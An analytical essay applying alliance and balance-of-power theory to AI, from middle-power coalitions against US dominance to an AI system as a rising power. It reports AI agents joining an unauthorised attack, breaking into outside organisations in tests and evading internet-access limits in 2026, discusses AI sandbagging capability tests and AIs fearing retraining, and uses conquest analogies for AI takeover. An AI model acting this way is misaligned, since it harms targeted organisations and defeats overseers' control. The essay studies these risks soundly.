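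In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things that AI needs. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. Members are siding with the leader in AI, partly to depend less on China. This is bandwagoning if they find the United States more threatening than China and balancing if they find it less so, but governments rarely say which country they consider the greater threat.

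The United States has also restricted access to AI models. According to guywj's blog post *The Future's Not Set*, American export controls on Fable, a model made by Anthropic, prompted the most ambitious proposal for a coalition of countries that are behind in AI.

### A joint project among middle powers

That proposal came from Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He writes about the middle powers, by which he means most advanced economies other than the United States and China. He told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that countries without leading models get all the risks of AI and few of its benefits.

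In *The Moonshot*, Leicht considers what it would take for these countries to build a leading model themselves. He thinks that none of them could do it alone, and that governments would have to pay because private investors outside the United States and China could not raise enough money. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and expects it to rise by roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay.

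According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, private investment in American AI was about $286 billion in 2025, and five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. Leicht's project would average $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what those five companies expect to spend. That might still be enough to build one good model, since a country can avoid depending on the leader without matching its whole industry.

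The members of a coalition on this scale would face the usual temptation to let others pay. If ten countries shared the cost equally, each would owe $50 billion; if one left, the others would each owe about $56 billion. The United States could offer the tenth country good terms on American models, which would save it $50 billion and give it better AI immediately. This wedge strategy would be cheap, and the United States could repeat it with the next country. Guywj notes that the members would have to resist American pressure without defecting, and worries that Leicht's honesty about the cost will become an excuse for doing nothing.

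Other proposals ask for less money or start from existing institutions. Contributors to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* include Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, and Ben Harack, a doctoral student at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* suggests the blueprint could matter to countries like Britain, which have significant AI capabilities but are far behind the leaders. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed laboratory modelled on Europe's centre for particle physics. It also recommends partnerships with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India.

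Europe already has some of the computing power. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion, and its five planned "gigafactories" are each supposed to have over 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. But those chips will probably come mostly from Nvidia, so a European project could still depend on American export policy.

Reed, who interviewed Leicht in June 2026, reports that Leicht thinks the joint project probably won't happen. His fallback is for countries to hold on to whatever stays scarce when intelligence becomes cheap. A country with good factories, for example, could make them work well with AI and refuse to sell its robot makers to American firms. This would give it bargaining power, though it would also give the United States a reason to build its own factories.

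Smaller forms of cooperation already exist. Taylor and Tan (2025) describe how laboratories and cloud providers in several countries pooled computing power to offer Apertus, a Swiss model that anyone can use. Amazon was one of the providers, so this was hardly a coalition against American firms. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) recommends that trusted countries with complementary strengths form small groups, and considers full independence in AI unattainable. In April 2026 the Canadian company Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha made a deal that Fortune (2026) presented as a sign that middle powers were becoming a counterweight to the United States and China.

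### Deals with the leader

Many of the same governments have made separate agreements with the United States. The United Arab Emirates went furthest. G42, its main AI company, reduced its ties with Chinese firms under American pressure, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. This fits Schweller's idea of bandwagoning for profit, since the Emirates gained chips and investment and the United States was not threatening to attack them.

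Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025, and American companies promised to invest billions of pounds in Britain. By December the United States had suspended the agreement over trade disputes. A country that sides with the leader in AI has to accept that the leader may change the terms, especially if the country has no other source of advanced AI.

South Korea joined Pax Silica and signed its own technology agreement with the United States, while its government paid for a large effort to develop Korean AI. Japan has followed a similar course. Both depend on American protection, so a national model is probably insurance against losing access to American ones, not an attempt to weaken the United States.

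| Policy | Main participants | Closest description | What makes it uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports to China | United States, Japan, the Netherlands | Balancing against China | They also protect the American lead in AI |
| State support for chips, rare-earth controls | China | Internal balancing against the United States | China would want its own chips anyway |
| Pax Silica | United States and partners | Bandwagoning with the leader in AI | Members may be balancing against China |
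| A joint frontier model | Proposed for middle powers | External balancing | It may only be meant to secure access to AI |
| Data centres and technology agreements | United Arab Emirates, Britain | Bandwagoning for gain | Some partners also support their own AI firms |
| Keeping scarce factories and skills | Proposed for middle powers | Waiting, with some insurance | It could later support a coalition |

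Apart from China, the countries that are behind have mostly sided with the United States or hedged. We would expect this if they do not fear an economic leader that protects many of them, but they may also be waiting because the US lead is still small. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind. A country that can switch to a nearly equal Chinese model has not yet had to decide how to respond if only one country had the best AI and refused to share it.

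## An AI system as the rising actor

Governments that worry about falling behind in AI mostly fear what another government would do with it, but some researchers fear the AI system itself. They expect that a very capable system pursuing aims its developers did not intend would gather money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any aim. People might unite against such a system as states united against Napoleon. They would have an advantage that Napoleon's enemies lacked, because they build and power the system.

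### Reasons to expect resistance

Louis XIV could buy Sweden's help because Sweden expected to survive a French victory. An AI system whose aims were incompatible with human survival could make a similar offer only by hiding those aims. Nearly everyone wants to survive, so nobody who understood the aims would have much reason to accept.

The system would also depend on its possible opponents at first. It would run on chips that companies own, use electricity that people generate and need technicians to replace broken hardware. The coalitions against Germany had to raise armies, whereas a company that found it was running a dangerous system might be able to shut it down in an afternoon, without allies.

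This is less reassuring if many companies run the system. Suppose ten companies each earn 5 units from it, and each would lose 100 if the system turned on people. A company that stops alone lowers the chance of this by only a tenth, because the other nine carry on, so it should stop only if it thinks the chance is above 50 percent. If all ten could agree to stop together, they should do so if the chance is above 5 percent. Between 5 and 50 percent, their shared interest in survival is not enough to make any one company stop alone.

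Real companies would also disagree about the chance. A system's good behavior while it was weak would give them little evidence either way, for the same reason that a weak state's restraint gives little evidence.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

One argument against expecting a coalition draws on sixteenth-century conquests. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) responds to the view that one actor could take over the world only by becoming stronger than everyone else combined. It points to three small European forces that quickly gained power over much larger societies.

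Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec emperor received him in the capital, Tenochtitlan, where the Spaniards took the emperor prisoner. In 1520 they fought their way out with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, whose people became their most important allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors for the final assault in 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards were therefore about 1 percent or less of their own side. They later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled the whole region.

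Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor that November. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz by 1515, which gave Portugal control over much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and shrewd diplomacy can sometimes win by exploiting local divisions. He warned that he was not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI.

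Historians would change several parts of this story. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) criticises accounts that credit a few exceptional Spaniards and leave out the native and African people who fought beside them. Ross Hassig's *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994) explains that Spanish guns, crossbows and horses broke up enemy formations, and much larger numbers of allied native troops exploited the gaps.

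Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for decades, though Kokotajlo describes it as a subject city thinking of rebellion. Its leaders fought Cortés before deciding to use him against their old enemy. This resembles Rhodes calling in Rome against Macedon, and from the Tlaxcalans' point of view it was balancing. They also did better than most of Spain's allies, keeping their own local government and some tax privileges for most of the colonial period.

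The conquests were slower and less complete than the famous dates suggest. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, and the last Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Portugal held ports and sea routes but conquered none of India's large states.

Disease is the most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox killed many people in Tenochtitlan before the final siege, and the Incas had just fought a civil war that may have followed an emperor's death in an epidemic. Critics argued that the Spaniards won because their opponents were already in disarray. Kokotajlo accepted that the conquests depended on disarray but thought it common enough for his argument to hold, because the invaders needed only local factions willing to help them overthrow the main power.

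His reply is reasonable, but he chose three successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four survived. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with over 600, wandered for years and died without conquering anything. A small force that exploits divisions can win, but the three cases cannot show how often that happens.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows a weakness in measuring danger by an actor's own share of power. The Spaniards did not come near the one-third share that tended to unite Europe's great powers until after the conquest. An AI system could be in the same position if people used it against one another. An American or Chinese leader who feared the other country more than the system might give the system more resources, as Tlaxcala gave Cortés an army.

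The comparison is weaker on supplies. Cortés received men and horses from Spain's Caribbean colonies, which nobody in Mexico could attack, while an AI system's supplies would come from the people it threatened. Yet the Spaniards also relied on their allies for food and porters. The allies could have starved them but did not while the alliance suited them.

### Bargaining with an AI system

People and an AI system might divide what they both want instead of fighting over it, as two states can. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses the standard bargaining model of war to examine why such a bargain might fail with AGI, by which Goldstein means AI with broadly human capabilities.

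Suppose, as in the earlier two-state example, that people and an AI system are dividing 100 units and that a war would cost each side 10. The AI system knows it has a 50 percent chance of winning, so it will accept nothing below 40. People think its chance is only 20 percent, so they expect 70 from a war and will offer the system at most 30. No bargain satisfies both, so they fight, although a 50–50 split would have left both better off. If better tests raised the human estimate to 35 percent, people would offer up to 45, and a deal would be possible. In general, a deal fails for lack of information when the two estimates differ by more than the combined costs of war, here 20 points.

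Goldstein gives three reasons to expect larger errors between people and AI than between states. First, people cannot measure AI capabilities well. A government can count its rival's tanks by satellite, but an AI system could hide much of its strength by deliberately doing badly on tests. Second, people cannot read an AI system's internal workings well enough to predict what it will do. Third, the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

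Powell noted that much formal work on war had concentrated on information problems, and he turned to commitment problems. Goldstein expects both between people and AI systems. An AI system's abilities could improve suddenly, so people would have little reason to trust a bargain it accepted while weak. He adds that the two sides may lack what Schelling called focal points, which are obvious places to stop, such as a river or a ban on one type of weapon. States have found such limits partly through a long shared history, which people and AI systems do not have.

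To address these causes, he recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how much they improve, designing systems to resemble people and letting AIs take part in democratic institutions. A limit on improvement would turn a sudden jump into smaller steps, but companies and governments would have to agree on it, so they would face the problem of the ten companies again. Voting rights seem the least practical, because a developer could make a million copies of an AI voter.

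The model also treats humanity as a single actor. If people are divided, the AI system does not need a bargain with all of them. It could offer one government better terms than any general agreement would, and that government might accept.

### Would other AI systems side with people?

A powerful AI system would probably not be the only one. Developers already use some AI systems to monitor others, and a system that threatened people could also threaten its competitors. If there are many such systems, they might therefore balance one another's power.

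As in the earlier example of three states, this would depend on which side the other systems feared more. An AI system with aims of its own might fear people, since they could delete or retrain it after the common enemy was gone. People who want such systems as allies may have to make believable promises about how they will treat them, which makes Goldstein's last remedy better justified than it first seems.

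This assumes that AI systems weigh their own survival as states do. A system successfully trained to help people would side with them whatever it stood to lose, and a badly trained one might not respond to offers at all. Systems from different developers also learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so the others might have the same fault that made one dangerous.

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation which found that many AI agents from one developer had joined an unauthorised attack in July. Agents can therefore cooperate against people's wishes, though the case is not evidence of what agents from rival developers would do.

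### Testing language models on alliances

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on 400 scenarios written by experts. A hundred of these concerned alliances. Each described a situation between two countries and asked whether one of them should balance or choose an alternative, which was to bandwagon in 36 scenarios, seek dominance in 33 and pass the buck in 31. The researchers repeated each scenario with different pairs of countries and averaged the results.

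Every model chose balancing more than 70 percent of the time. A model picking at random would have chosen it half the time, because every question offered balancing and one of the alternatives. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this design raises the figure. Seeking dominance was the least popular choice. Qwen2 72B chose it most often, in about 7 percent of all its answers, or roughly a fifth of the times it was available.

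These models were giving advice to countries and had nothing at stake. Balancing is also the textbook answer in much of the writing they trained on, and the argument for it in the published example mentions the danger of domination. The results are better evidence of what models have read than of what an AI system would do if another one were growing stronger. The models are also old, since the researchers ran the commercial ones in December 2024.

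In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models play against copies of themselves. In each round, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking while the others did nothing, second best if nobody attacked, worse in a mutual attack, and worst by doing nothing while another attacked. For each of four models, he ran 20 games in each of four versions, 320 in all. The table shows the share that ended in war.

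| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81% |
| Two agents, told there are 10 rounds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 43% |

Chupilkin reads the increase in wars with three agents as support for the view that a world of several powers is less stable than a world of two. But part of the increase comes simply from having one more agent that might attack. GPT-5 Mini's 75 percent war rate with two agents is what we would see if each independently attacked half the time. Three such agents would go to war 87.5 percent of the time without any of them becoming more aggressive. Claude Sonnet's rise from no wars with two agents to six in 20 games with three is better evidence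 that a third agent changed behaviour.

The agents could not form alliances or choose whom to attack. In 51 of the 65 wars among three agents, at least two attacked at once, but they were not cooperating. The game therefore has little bearing on whether two weaker agents would unite against a stronger one. Its most relevant result may be that messages made war less common, even though the agents did not have to keep their promises. Chupilkin does not treat the results as direct evidence about states.

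*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) comes closer to studying coalitions. In it, eight newer models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a five-round dispute over Greenland. The paper's theory treats resistance within an alliance as a threshold problem. Suppose that upholding a rule is worth 4 units to an ally, enforcing it costs 10 units shared equally among those who join, and staying quiet is worth 1 unit. The ally should then join only if at least three others do.

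Adl and Williams predicted that instructing Russia to act as a spoiler would push the alliance below its threshold and cause more escalation, meaning military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive statements or threats to leave the alliance. Instead, such moves fell from 22.2 to 16.1 percent of the total in the English-language games. Adl and Williams suggest that an obvious troublemaker may have encouraged the others to show restraint.

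That may be right, but the measure cannot confirm it, because an alliance that gave in to the United States would also escalate less. A more basic problem is that Adl and Williams label 317 of the 2,572 English games as mock data, apparently produced by a stand-in program instead of a model, and their count of observations suggests that the main tests include these games. If the mock games were more common with one version of Russia than the other, they could account for part of the difference.

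The prompt's wording also changed the results a great deal. Escalation rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent when the prompt presented an American takeover of Greenland as a real possibility, but was only 10.9 percent when it stressed international law instead. A model whose behavior depends this much on a few sentences may act very differently when it controls real money or computers.

### What developers and governments did in 2026

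The July attack was one of several incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had allowed. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models (Axios, August 2026), and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Its rival Anthropic had also found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

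On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though ETV Bharat (September 2026) reported that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

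OpenAI stopped much more of its work later that month. Press Trust of India (September 2026) traced the decision to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press (September 2026) linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters (September 2026).

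Governments acted in the same weeks. On 25 September the United States announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios (September 2026). Four days later President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary and had no legal force, according to NDTV Profit (September 2026). Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. In October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (October 2026).

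### Incidents or growing capability?

The timing suggests that incidents were the main cause of the response. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in September 2026 that the best models' scores on its capabilities index had risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If growing ability alone had prompted the response, we would expect companies to have gradually become more cautious. Instead, Anthropic loosened its rules in February, dropping a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, February 2026). Most of the pauses and agreements came within 11 weeks of the July attack.

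Capability still mattered. In early August, OpenAI paused some internal work on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk, according to Reuters (August 2026). Amodei wrote in September that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves, a worry more about future power than past accidents. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, had also begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, according to Axios (September 2026).

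The two causes are hard to separate, because weaker agents could not have done what these agents did. The incidents probably led people to act on a worry that many already had, much as the occupation of Prague did in Britain.

### Do these responses amount to a coalition?

These arrangements fall well short of a counter-coalition because their members have promised one another little and named no actor they intend to stop. OpenAI paused its own models, which is closer to a government disciplining its army than to an alliance against a neighbour. Under the accord, companies are asked to check themselves, and the American-Chinese channel commits neither country to limiting its AI.

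Competitors also kept releasing new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, after strengthening its controls, according to AFP (September 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, within days of OpenAI's second and larger pause, according to Reuters (September 2026). Google announced a new flagship model on 30 September but restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google (September 2026). Nothing in the accord reduces what a company loses by pausing alone.

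The two matching promises on evaluators come closest to an alliance, since each company gave up some secrecy and could see whether the other did too. If outside evaluators made AI capabilities easier to measure, they would also reduce the kind of error Goldstein worries about. The channel between Washington and Beijing could become more important if it made each government less likely to treat an AI system as a weapon against the other.

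People also had unusually clear warnings in 2026. The agents acted while they were still easy to stop, and their developers could trace what they had done. The responses took between a few days and about two months. A system that gathered resources legally, kept its customers happy and waited would give people no such warning, and companies that paused after an attack might see no reason to pause over a rising market share.
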